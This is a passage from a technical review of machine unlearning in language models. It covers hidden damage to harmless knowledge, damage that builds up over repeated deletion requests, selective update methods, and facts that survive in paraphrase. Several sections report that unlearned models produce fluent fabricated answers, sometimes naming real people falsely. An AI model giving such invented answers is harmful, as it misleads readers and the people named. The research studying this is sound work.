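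Ko and colleagues kept the searched questions because the unlearned model had already failed them, so a failure rate close to 100% was almost inevitable. The 98.7% for RMU means that answers to 74 of the 75 selected questions got the lowest grade. These rates do not estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary use, and they cannot be used to rank the methods, because each method had its own set of questions. The keyword questions allow a fairer comparison between the three methods that shared a model and a forget set, though they too concentrate on topics close to the forget set.

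The search shows that a developer can find many harmless questions that the original model answers and the unlearned model cannot. For example, the RMU model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to other sciences. The original model may also fail to answer some of the questions found, since the filters did not check that it could. On the questions found for the three gradient-based methods, the original model averaged only about 6 out of 10, although at most 1% of its answers got the lowest grade.

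### New holes after repair

Ko and colleagues tried to repair a model unlearned with Yao and colleagues' method by fine-tuning it on the questions it had failed. After ordinary training on these questions, no keyword question got the lowest grade, but 10% of the answers to the forget-set questions were harmful again. A new search also found other questions, 65.5% of which got the lowest grade. When they used a KL loss to pull the model's answers back towards the original model's, the share of newly found questions with the lowest grade fell to 15%, but 90% of the answers to the forget-set questions became harmful, so the repair largely undid the unlearning.

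They then added the holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, searching for new holes after each round. Each round used 600 questions from the latest search, 100 keyword questions and 117 TruthfulQA questions, and stopped once the harmful answers were gone.

| Retain set | Keyword questions graded 1 | Newly searched questions graded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 38.5% | 89.4% |
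| With holes, round 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| With holes, round 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| With holes, round 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

Protection was weak even for the questions in the retain set. The average grade on the 600 searched questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. The keyword results also varied widely between rounds, and round 2 was worse than the version without protection, even though its retain set included 100 of the keyword questions. These swings suggest that where the damage occurs depends heavily on the details of each training run. The last column again contains questions selected for failure, so it shows that the search kept finding failures, but its small changes mean little.

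Ko and colleagues conclude that before developers start unlearning, they need to predict which harmless knowledge is at risk. They tested only one method, with a retain set of 817 questions, so a much larger retain set might work better.

### Models that process images, and milder side effects

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar damage in models that answer questions about images. The researchers suspected that unlearning harmful instructions also harms a model's ability to use the general form of instructions. To test this, they extracted patterns such as numbered steps or "fill A with B" from harmful answers and built 800 prompts that used them for harmless purposes, such as organizing an event. The table shows three of their methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet is a general test for such models.

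| Model | Attacks that drew harmful answers | MM-Vet | Answer quality on harmless prompts (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| Gradient ascent + retain terms | 60.3% | 24.2 | 2.85 |
| NPO | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0% | 25.3 | 1.47 |

RMU is the clearest example of a knowledge hole that the benchmark missed. It eliminated harmful answers and kept its MM-Vet score, but could hardly answer the harmless prompts. Gradient ascent with retain terms had much the same hidden damage, without removing the harmful answers. NPO's collapse was visible in its benchmark scores, which fell to zero. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gradient ascent barely affected answer quality (7.13, compared with 7.19), but harmful answers rose from 17.0% to 24.8%. You et al. call knowledge holes a systematic consequence of unlearning, but their evidence for gradient ascent comes from only one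 of the two models.

The remedy proposed by You et al. resembles the preservation loss for general words. It compares the model's activations with those of a frozen reference model and filters out the strongest shared patterns before applying RMU's forgetting loss. It also trains the model on the ordinary words of the harmful answers, with the key terms masked and the image blank. On LLaVA, this eliminated harmful answers and kept answer quality at 7.07. On Qwen, harmful answers rose to 80.3%, far above the original rate, compared with 18.7% without the filter. They think that Qwen's smaller internal representation made content harder to separate from form, and that the filter protected the wrong patterns.

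Some unlearning methods cause much less damage. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter without using gradient ascent. One language model read paired answers from the two versions and proposed a description of how they differed. Another language model then used the description to guess which version had written new answers. Pope and colleagues kept a description only if these guesses were more accurate than chance in a statistical test that corrected for the number of descriptions tried.

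None of the 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. About 10 of 50 passed on sentence-completion prompts about people and other subjects. According to those that passed, the unlearned version more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. The differences were slight, and the best description scored 0.644, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

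Pope and colleagues' procedure tests for differences in typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. Ko and colleagues' search finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Running both on the same gradient-ascent model would reveal more about the damage than running either alone.

### Damage from repeated requests

A company that offers unlearning would receive requests over time, so each round after the first would start from an already altered model. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed early on how damage can build up. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ten old books and then removed the books one at a time, starting with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Their version of gradient difference used random replies and a KL retain term. Their own method is called stable sequential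 unlearning (SSU).

| Requests so far | Gradient ascent: MMLU | MT-Bench | Gradient difference: MMLU | MT-Bench | SSU: MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.66 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.65 | 8.0 | 0.66 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0.66 | 8.0 | 0.64 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.6 | 0.64 | 4.9 | 0.64 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.61 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 8.0 |

Under gradient ascent, the MMLU score fell from 0.58 after the first unlearning request to 0.31 after the fifth, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The decline then slowed, perhaps because Dou and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth. Under gradient difference, the MMLU score hardly moved, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.0 to 4.9 between the fourth and fifth requests. A developer who ran only one of the two tests could have missed one of these declines.

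The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model broke sooner. Under gradient ascent, its MMLU score stayed at about 0.60 for the first three requests while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 to 3.9. After the fourth request, both scores were zero. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, found that unlearning four successive batches of 32 passages did almost no damage. Dou and colleagues unlearned whole books, which contain far more text, and trained for a full pass through each one instead of stopping at a forgetting threshold.

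The study is weaker as a test of forgetting, because the Llama model had apparently memorized little of *Sherlock Holmes* to begin with. Before unlearning, its continuations of passages from the text had a ROUGE-L score of 0.153, compared with 0.138 for books it was never meant to forget. After gradient ascent the *Sherlock Holmes* score was 0.143, so the first fall in MMLU came with only a small reduction in overlap.

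### Selective updates

SSU kept more of the model's abilities partly by changing fewer parameters. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the book, with some passages deliberately paired with the wrong continuations. It updates only the parameters with large gradients, using a cut-off based on one standard deviation from the mean. It then subtracts the resulting change from the current model, much as Huang and colleagues' method does.

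When Dou and colleagues let SSU update every parameter, benchmark scores fell faster with each request. A simpler subtraction method, without selection or mismatched text, scored zero on MMLU at the ninth request. Updating only selected parameters therefore seems to help on Llama, where SSU also finished ahead of NPO on MMLU (0.60 against 0.55). On Mistral, the two were level on MMLU after six requests, and NPO was slightly ahead on MT-Bench (7.4 against 7.3). But SSU reduced the overlap with the sixth book from 0.161 to 0.148, while NPO reduced it only to 0.157.

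Large gradients identify parameters that matter for the forget set, but those parameters may matter just as much for other answers. Disruption masking, the technique that *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* recommends, checks for this conflict. It computes the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the retain loss, and changes a parameter only if the two have the same sign. Take three parameters and a small learning rate η:

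| Parameter | Unlearning gradient | Retain gradient | Update allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | No |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | No |

For a small step, the retain loss changes by −η times the sum, over the updated parameters, of the products of the two gradients. Updating all three parameters would raise the retain loss by 0.06η, while updating only the first lowers it by 0.03η. Unlearning is then slower, since the unlearning loss falls by 0.09η instead of 0.14η. A retain term is meant to repair damage as training goes on, whereas the mask blocks updates that would cause it.

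The researchers combined the mask with meta-learning, which here means repeatedly letting a copy of the model relearn the unwanted material so that training can find and remove what is left. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, the strongest earlier method they tested, in resisting attempts to retrain the forgotten abilities. This figure does not measure how many harmless answers the model kept.

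A commenter on the post objected that one comparison let the retain loss rise so much that the baseline model would have been practically useless. The author who replied conceded that the baseline would have compared better at a lower learning rate, but said it would have needed much longer training. The commenter also found the drop in accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge surprisingly small. The author agreed, and said this was mainly because the method was still not selective enough and the training text overlapped little with the test.

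The mask also protects only what its retain examples represent. If those examples include no questions about capitals, the retain gradient may not block an update that makes the model forget that Rome is the capital of Italy. Ko and colleagues' failed repairs suggest that these examples are hard to choose, because new damage appeared outside each retain set they tried.

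## Fluent false answers in place of forgotten facts

Training that protects the retain set also protects the sentence patterns that the retained answers share with the forgotten ones. A model can therefore lose a fact but keep the sentence that used to contain it. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model trained with NPO and a cross-entropy retain term on TOFU's 1% task. They asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956, who in the data is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model's reply was grammatical and repeated the birthplace and date correctly, but it named the author as Fatima Al-Sabah, which suits the place but is wrong.

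### How a wrong name fills the gap

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their samples from NPO with a retain term. The pattern fits their conjecture that the retain term preserves the templates while the NPO term removes the particular facts.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Take the answer "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels". The forget loss pushes down every word in it. But "was born in" also occurs in answers about other authors, so the retain term pushes those words back up. Let λ be the weight of the retain term, s the similarity between the two contexts, and W the weight on the forget-set push (always 1 for GA). If the model gives a template word about the same probability p in both contexts, then in a classifier like Ren and Sutherland's its logit changes in proportion to

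net push = (λs − W) × (1 − p)

With λ = 1 and s = 0.8, the net push under GA is −0.2 × (1 − p), so the template slowly weakens. NPO starts with the same push, but once W falls to 0.54, the net push becomes +0.26 × (1 − p) and the template recovers.

Retained answers follow "was born in" with other places, so the retain term supports those place names there, but not Brussels. The model still produces an intact sentence that needs a place name, but training has pushed it strongly away from the true one.

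Gradient ascent could also leave a model more confident in the false answer than it was in the true one. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* points out that lowering the recorded token's probability does not guarantee a rise in entropy. In the earlier four-word example, the model's entropy was at first equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely words, but it fell to the equivalent of about 1.1 after five steps of gradient ascent. The model then gave Ghent a probability of 0.98, whereas it had given the true answer only 0.60 before unlearning.

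Zhang and colleagues' main evidence for their conjecture is that forget quality rose at first as they gave the retain term more weight. It fell at higher weights, they think because the NPO term then had too little influence. Larger steps do not explain the initial rise, since AdamW rescales them. The result fits their explanation but does not confirm it, because forget quality compares the probabilities of answers written in advance, not the sentences the model produces, and the researchers did not track template words and names separately. A model can also still give the true fact after unlearning. For example, an NPO model tested by Li and colleagues still answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes mainly in English.

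### The attention-shifting study

In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how often unlearned models fabricate answers. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on TOFU and made it forget five randomly chosen authors (100 question-answer pairs). All the methods trained small add-on modules called adapters and left the model's own parameters unchanged. Methods that needed retained data received as many retained examples as forget-set examples.

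Besides GA and NPO, the researchers tested two methods that act on the logits. The inverted hinge loss (IHL) penalizes the recorded token and favours a likely alternative. Unlearning from logit difference (ULD) trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its logits from the original model's. For example, if the original model gives Brussels a logit of 6, London 3 and banana −2, and the assistant gives Brussels 5 and the others 0, the resulting logits are 1, 3 and −2, and London has a probability of 0.88. ULD removes the recorded answer, but the model is then likely to name the next most plausible city.

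Tan and colleagues' own method, attention shifting (AS), changes the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences a prediction. AS reduces the weights on words likely to carry facts, such as nouns, verbs and names, and rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1. If these words hold 80% of the attention, cutting their weights by 99% leaves them with about 4% after rescaling. The adapters learn to reproduce the altered pattern, while another loss term strengthens attention to important words in the retained examples.

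GPT-4 received the question, the recorded answer and the model's answer, and made two yes-or-no judgments:

- Reproduction means that the answer reveals the forgotten content, directly or by implication, even in different words.
- Hallucination means that the answer adds coherent but incorrect information that was not in the original.

AS scored 0% on both. GA and NPO hallucinated more when the researchers combined them with a retain term, and the two logit methods had elevated rates of hallucination and reproduction. Tan and colleagues think the retain term brings back part of the forgotten knowledge. The template explanation would also predict this increase, because gibberish does not count as hallucination and a model that can still form sentences can state something false.

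The table gives the other main results. The accuracy figures are for questions about the remaining fictitious authors and for general questions about real authors and the world.

| Method | Forget quality | Accuracy, other fictitious authors | Accuracy, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
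| GA + KL | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| IHL | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| ULD | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| AS | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy on questions about the other fictitious authors by 0.47, to 0.23. Adding a cross-entropy retain term brought it back to 0.68, close to the original, but accuracy on general questions recovered only to 0.67. The KL term barely helped, although in Yao and colleagues' trials it protected the model better than cross-entropy did.

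Here is how the models answered when asked where Evelyn Desmet was born. GA, NPO and IHL each had a retain term.

| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | Brussels, Belgium |
| GA | "Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and evelyn" |
| NPO | "everybody." |
| IHL | Garbled text that ends by calling her a Belgian author |
| ULD | London, England |
| AS | "Nobody knows." |

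ULD had the highest forget quality, 0.89, even though it invented a birthplace, while AS, which did not invent one, had the second-lowest, 0.17. A developer who ranked the methods by forget quality would therefore choose ULD. The false answer did not itself raise ULD's score, since forget quality depends on truth ratios. But the retrained model also invents answers, so a method can come close to it without becoming less likely to invent them.

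The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because 0.17 is still above the usual passing mark of 0.05. Every other score in the table also passes, including that of plain GA, which failed on Zhang and colleagues' 5% task. This task has half as many forget-set questions, so the statistical test was probably less sensitive. Tan and colleagues also ran ULD without its usual paraphrased examples and calibration, so it may perform better in its standard form.

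Another of their examples shows a sentence template breaking partway through. In the data, Jaime Vasquez's father is a chef and his mother is a writer. Asked about them, the GA model wrote that his "father was a counselor, and his mother worked as a", then produced nonsense where the second occupation should have been. The model may have taken "counselor" from another author in TOFU, Evelyn Desmet, whose father has that job, though a single match could be a coincidence.

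### Is "Nobody knows" a true answer?

Taken literally, "Nobody knows" is false. TOFU gives Evelyn Desmet's birthplace as Brussels, and if she were real, she and her family would presumably know it. For a model that has lost the fact, the only truthful answer is "I don't know." Because "Nobody knows" is coherent but incorrect, GPT-4 would class it as a hallucination if it followed its instructions strictly. The 0% rate depends on treating the answer as a refusal.

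The other AS answers make it doubtful that the model was refusing. It replied "blank" when asked which genre Desmet writes in, and "nobody" when asked about the themes of another author's biographies. Models trained with GA and NPO also produced "nobody" repeatedly, often in the middle of gibberish. "Nobody knows" may therefore be an empty output that happens to suit a question about a birthplace. It is still less harmful than "London, England", because few readers would pass it on as a fact about her.

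The hallucination rate also depended on how strongly AS suppressed attention:

| Cut in attention to fact-bearing words | Fall in ROUGE-L on the forget set | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 87% | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.00 |

A cut of 0.80 removed most of the recorded wording, but the model still fabricated in about half of its answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that a moderate cut spreads attention over grammatical words, so the model continues without a clear focus, while a cut of 0.99 leaves too little for it to construct an answer. Even at the strongest setting, the model hallucinated 5% to 7% of its answers when the researchers reworded the questions or added errors to them.

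### Training substitutes on purpose

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, deliberately trained a model to substitute other answers for what it had learned. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to respond roughly as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They decided against a reversed loss, partly because it would penalize "Harry" after "Hello. My name is", which would damage the model's understanding of the phrase more than its knowledge of the books. They also expected that, for a sentence about Harry's two best friends, gradient ascent would take many steps to stop the model from answering "Ron", and the model would then switch to "Hermione".

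Their alternative was to estimate what a model unfamiliar with the books would predict, and train towards that. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it produced Harry Potter material even more readily. The tokens whose logits rose in this "reinforced" copy were the ones to avoid:

generic logit = original logit − α × max(0, reinforced logit − original logit)

They set α to 5. Suppose Ron, Hermione and Sarah have logits of 8, 7 and 4, and the extra training raises Ron and Hermione by 1 each. The generic logits are then 3, 2 and 4, and Sarah becomes the target. The formula fails if the reinforced copy raises Hermione's logit relative to Ron's. If Ron's logit falls in that copy while Hermione's rises, Ron's generic logit stays at 8 and Ron remains the target.

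Eldan and Russinovich therefore combined the formula with a dictionary. GPT-4 picked out about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books and supplied generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. The researchers ran the original model on the altered passages and used its predictions as the generic logits. They then fine-tuned the model to make those predictions on the unaltered text. This could teach the model to write inconsistent sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To reduce such errors, they left repeated appearances of a name within a passage out of the loss.

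After about one hour of final fine-tuning on a graphics processor, the model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". Such an answer counts as a success on the familiarity score because it reveals nothing from the books, even though it is false.

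False substitutes can also name real people unrelated to the forget set. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts but placed it in a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist who wrote no such series. Readers may have trouble telling such inventions from facts. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply arguing that Harry Potter is harder to remove than Eldan and Russinovich reported, includes an apology to the fantasy novelist Jasper Fforde, whom its author had mistaken for a hallucination.

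### False answers to unrelated questions

Training on falsehoods can make a model less truthful in general. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared this approach with GA and NPO on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about real public figures. The substitution methods included counterfactual tuning (CFT), which trains on passages containing false biographies, and AltPO, which trains on false answers to questions. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column comes from HaluEval, a hallucination test unrelated to the forgotten people.

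| Method | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, retain set | Hallucination rate, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.92 | 29% |
| GA | 0.47 | 0.79 | 34% |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.73 | 34% |
| CFT | 0.62 | 0.53 | 62% |
| AltPO | 0.28 | 0.53 | 55% |

The two substitution methods roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Ye and colleagues call this "hallucination spillover" and attribute it to the model learning to fabricate answers in general. They describe the effect of GA and NPO as negligible, although an increase of five percentage points is one more hallucination in every 20 answers. On Mistral 7B, CFT had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 18% to 29%, while AltPO raised it to 43%.

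These figures measure spillover, not how often GA and NPO models fabricate facts about the people they were meant to forget. Individual answers suggest that NPO can cause spillover on retained questions too. In the data, Yevgeny Grimkov has published nine novels. One of Yuan and colleagues' NPO models, which was supposed to keep that fact, said five and then listed titles, some twice. Its opening sentence still has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.88 because seven of the eight words in the recorded answer are in place.

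Deliberate substitutes can also contradict one another. If a developer generates each false passage separately, Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. Some conflicts are less direct, such as when a father and a grandfather are invented independently and the resulting family is impossible. Ye and colleagues compared the gradients from pairs of passages about the same person. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages pulled the model in opposing directions, compared with nearly half the pairs of false ones.

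To remove the conflicts, they had a language model write a single consistent false biography for each person and generated every passage about that person from it. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.49 with the inconsistent passages to 0.38 with the consistent ones, while accuracy on the retain set was 0.57 with both. Mixing in just 10% inconsistent passages raised forget-set accuracy to 0.51. Consistency therefore made the forgetting more effective, but it did little for truthfulness, as the TruthfulQA score was 0.51 with either kind of passage.

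### When is a wrong guess a failure?

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly defends false answers. Its method subtracts parameter changes, like Huang and colleagues' method, but weights each parameter separately. One test question asks which tour guide in Rome described conditions to the BBC as "nightmarish". The original model names Felicity Hinton. After unlearning with two versions of the method, the model names Alessandro Russo, and the paper labels both answers "Success". NPO fails because the model still names Hinton, and after GA the model repeats "the".

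A false answer to a retained question, by contrast, counts as a failure. When asked about the half-life of a plutonium isotope, the NPO model changed 24,000 years to 14,000, which the paper labels "Fail". The test is whether the retrained model would have known the answer. The paper argues that false answers about forgotten people may come from the original fine-tuning and not from unlearning, since even the retrained model hallucinates about them.

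There is a reasonable privacy argument for this position. A guess by a model that never saw the data reveals nothing about the data, whereas a model that refuses to discuss one person but answers questions about everyone else may reveal that the person asked for deletion. Requiring the unlearned model to admit ignorance also sets a standard that the retrained model might not meet.

However, a false answer is not necessarily the kind of guess a retrained model would make. An uninformed model should answer a yes-or-no question correctly about half the time, but gradient ascent pushes specifically against the true answer. If it made a model answer "no" whenever the truth was "yes", and the reverse, anyone who noticed could recover every fact by inverting the answers. To meet the retrained-model standard, the unlearned model would have to be wrong about as often as the retrained one, and a single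 invented name is not enough evidence of that.

Yuan and colleagues object to false answers even when they match the retrained model's. A user cannot tell whether such an answer results from unlearning or from a language model's ordinary tendency to make things up. Other people may believe and repeat it, and the person concerned might then have to disclose the real facts to correct the record, which would defeat the purpose of the deletion request. Yuan and colleagues also see a risk of litigation. *Unlearners Can Lie* goes further and classifies fabricated substitutes as dishonest in themselves.

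Despite this objection, false answers still improve forgetting scores. Yuan and colleagues' measure of forgetting includes an entailment score, for which a separate model checks whether each answer supports the recorded fact. A contradiction lowers the entailment score and so raises the forgetting score. The answer naming Fatima Al-Sabah counts as a contradiction, so it improves the result even though the researchers recommend against such answers. Contradictions also raise Xu and colleagues' forgetting rate.

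The two standards protect different people. If the Rome example involved a deletion request from Hinton, the new answer would remove her name, as she wanted. But it would give readers a false account of who spoke to the BBC, and any real tour guide called Alessandro Russo would be credited with something he hadn't said. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic* accepts that refusing to answer is a promising direction and suggests two ways to reduce false answers. A developer could add a parameter change learned from "I don't know" replies, or reduce hallucination in the model before unlearning begins. The same answer would meet both standards if the retrained model also admitted ignorance.

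## Facts that survive in paraphrase, in part or inside the model

Some unlearned models still give the true answer in different words. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning because the usual scores fall while the fact remains. They illustrate it with two unlearned versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, both trained on TOFU's 10% task.

The gradient-ascent version, which repeated "always", scored zero for the probability of the recorded answer, for ROUGE-L and for the truth ratio. (Li and colleagues subtract the truth ratio from 1, so a lower score means less knowledge.) The NPO version also seemed to have lost the facts. On a question about the language in which Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes, unlearning reduced the probability from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 and the truth-ratio score from 0.63 to 0.34. Yet its answer was "She mainly writes in English",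 which is correct.

ROUGE-L is low because the reply shares only three of the recorded answer's 15 words in order. The probability is low because it is calculated only for the recorded wording.

### A fact or a guess?

"English" could also be a guess. The question is in English, and a model never trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might well give the same answer. Suppose a model that retained the fact would always answer "English", and a model without it would do so 80% of the time. The reply would then be only 1.25 times as likely from the first model as from the second, which is very weak evidence that the fact survived. To judge the reply, we would need to know how the retrained model answers, and Li and colleagues' example doesn't include that.

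Another of their examples is much harder to explain as a guess. When they asked the NPO model for a book by the invented author Xin Lee Williams on the same theme as "The Town That Drowned", it gave the recorded title, "The Village That Vanished". If a model without the fact would guess that title once in a thousand attempts, a model that remembered it would be 1,000 times as likely to give it. But the reply's ROUGE-L score was only 0.36, below the average of 0.41 for Yuan and colleagues' retrained model, which did not know the facts.

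Partial answers are harder to classify. Gradient difference produced "The Village That Crumbled", and weighted gradient ascent produced "The Village That Withered". Each has three of the title's four words. The models may have retained part of the title or copied the pattern of "The Town That Drowned", which was in the question.

Some of the supposed leaks only repeat information from the question. When asked how Wei-Jun Chen's childhood in Taipei inspired his work on sustainability, the NPO model replied that growing up in Taipei had greatly influenced his writing on sustainability. Li and colleagues count this as surviving knowledge, but the question had already supplied both the place and the subject.

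### How likely alternatives behave during training

To test whether the problem was general, Li and colleagues collected a range of answers from the original model using beam search, which builds several answers in parallel and keeps the most probable at each step. They sorted the answers into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the least likely 40%. They then used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the original response.

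The most likely answers were the closest. The NPO model's answers scored only slightly below them and above the middle group, while the retrained model's answers were much less similar. Guessing and repetition alone should not produce a large gap between the two models, because a retrained model can also guess "English" or repeat the words of a question. On average, the NPO model seems to have kept something that the retrained model never had. The ratings do not measure how many facts it kept, because an answer can be close in meaning without giving the important detail.

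Li and colleagues also tracked each group's probability during training. The most likely answers lost their early gains under GA but kept them under NPO, which fits the idea that NPO leaves paraphrases in place because its updates weaken as training proceeds.

### Suppressing the model's own likely answers

The proposed remedy, bootstrapping, trains the model to avoid its own likely answers as well as the recorded one. It has a token version (BS-T) and a sequence version (BS-S).

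BS-T spreads the downward push over several tokens. At each position, it finds the k tokens that the model currently considers most likely and scales their probabilities to add up to 1. Let q(v) be the scaled probability of token v, or zero if v is not among the k tokens. The loss is

BS-T loss = Σ t(v) × log p(v), summed over the vocabulary

where t(v) = λ × q(v) for an alternative token and t(v) = (1 − λ) + λ × q(v) for the recorded one. Setting λ to 0 gives the GA loss.

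We can check what this does to the alternatives by letting training change each logit directly, as in the Brussels example. For an alternative v among the k tokens, one step of size h gives

change in logit = h × p(v) × (1 − λ/M)

where M is the k tokens' total probability before scaling. Under GA the factor in brackets is 1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 and k = 10. Ten tokens usually hold nearly all the probability in a confident model, so the factor is about 0.8. The alternative's logit still rises, only more slowly.

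In the Brussels example with k = 2, λ = 0.2 and h = 1, the probability of Ghent rises from 0.30 to 0.41 instead of 0.44. The push would reverse only if λ exceeded M, and the researchers tried values only up to 0.6. Yet in their measurements, the most likely alternative answers lost probability throughout training. These answers share many words with the recorded one, so losses on the shared words may outweigh the smaller gains on the other words.

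BS-S samples several high-probability whole answers to each forget-set question and adds them to the forget set. If "She mainly writes in English" is among them, training directly lowers its probability. The developer can sample once before training or resample as the model changes.

The table shows results on TOFU's 10% task, where every unlearning method had a retain term. The forgetting score combines four automatic measures, including the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's rating of fluency. Higher is better for both scores.

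| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: forgetting | Utility | Llama 3.1 8B: forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

BS-S clearly improves on gradient difference, but it beats NPO on the larger model by only 0.01 on each score. NPO matches the retrained model's forgetting score on both models, even though the judge found NPO's answers much closer to the original. The forgetting score therefore barely detects the problem that bootstrapping is meant to solve, so it cannot confirm that bootstrapping solves it.

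Li and colleagues report that an LLM judge gave both versions of bootstrapping higher similarity ratings than the other methods, and they treat a high rating as a sign of stronger forgetting. But in their published instructions for the judge, 5 means that an answer has identical meaning and 0 means that its meaning is completely different. If the judge used that scale, the higher ratings would mean that more of the original content had survived.

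BS-T no longer answers that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English, but it gives a fabricated answer instead, "the Taiwanese dialect". BS-S gives a long, partly garbled reply about her "commonplace language". For Xin Lee Williams, BS-T invents "The City That Lights Out" and BS-S "The Streetpiece That Split".

On another question, the remedy leaves the main fact in the answer. Aysha Al-Hashim's books are available in French, Spanish and Arabic as well as English. When asked whether they are available in other languages, the BS-T model's answer is that they are available in many, without naming any.

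Bootstrapping can also lower a model's scores below those of the retrained model, which serves as the standard. On MUSE-Books, a benchmark that uses the Harry Potter novels, both versions scored 0 on questions about the books to be forgotten, while the retrained model scored 0.30. On retained material, they scored about 0.39, compared with the retrained model's 0.69. BS-S needs more memory for each answer it samples, and both versions are sensitive to λ, which a developer usually has to tune again for each model and dataset.

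### Reworded, reversed and indirect questions

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) varies the questions, whereas Li and colleagues kept them fixed and examined how the answers changed. The paper's benchmark, UGBench, tests 13 methods on TOFU, ZsRE (a set of factual questions that researchers often use to test edits to a model's knowledge) and questions about Harry Potter. The methods include GA and NPO, each alone and with either retain term.

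Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Prince William is a son of Prince Charles. UGBench covers four other ways to reach the fact:

- Rewording: which person is Prince Charles's son?
- Another name: who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?
- Reversed relation: who is the father of Prince William?
- One-step inference: when is the birthday of Prince Charles's son?

The table shows scores on TOFU's 5% task for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. ULD is the method that subtracts an assistant model's logits.

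| Model | Original wording: ROUGE-L | Answer probability | Reworded questions: ROUGE-L | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| GA | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| ULD | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Answers to the reworded questions remain far more probable than in the retrained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the methods make models forget particular wordings but not the underlying facts. The left half of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most of these models had barely forgotten the original wording either. Plain GA still gave the recorded answers a probability of 0.83. The researchers tuned the learning rates so that all the methods kept similar utility, which probably made the unlearning too gentle.

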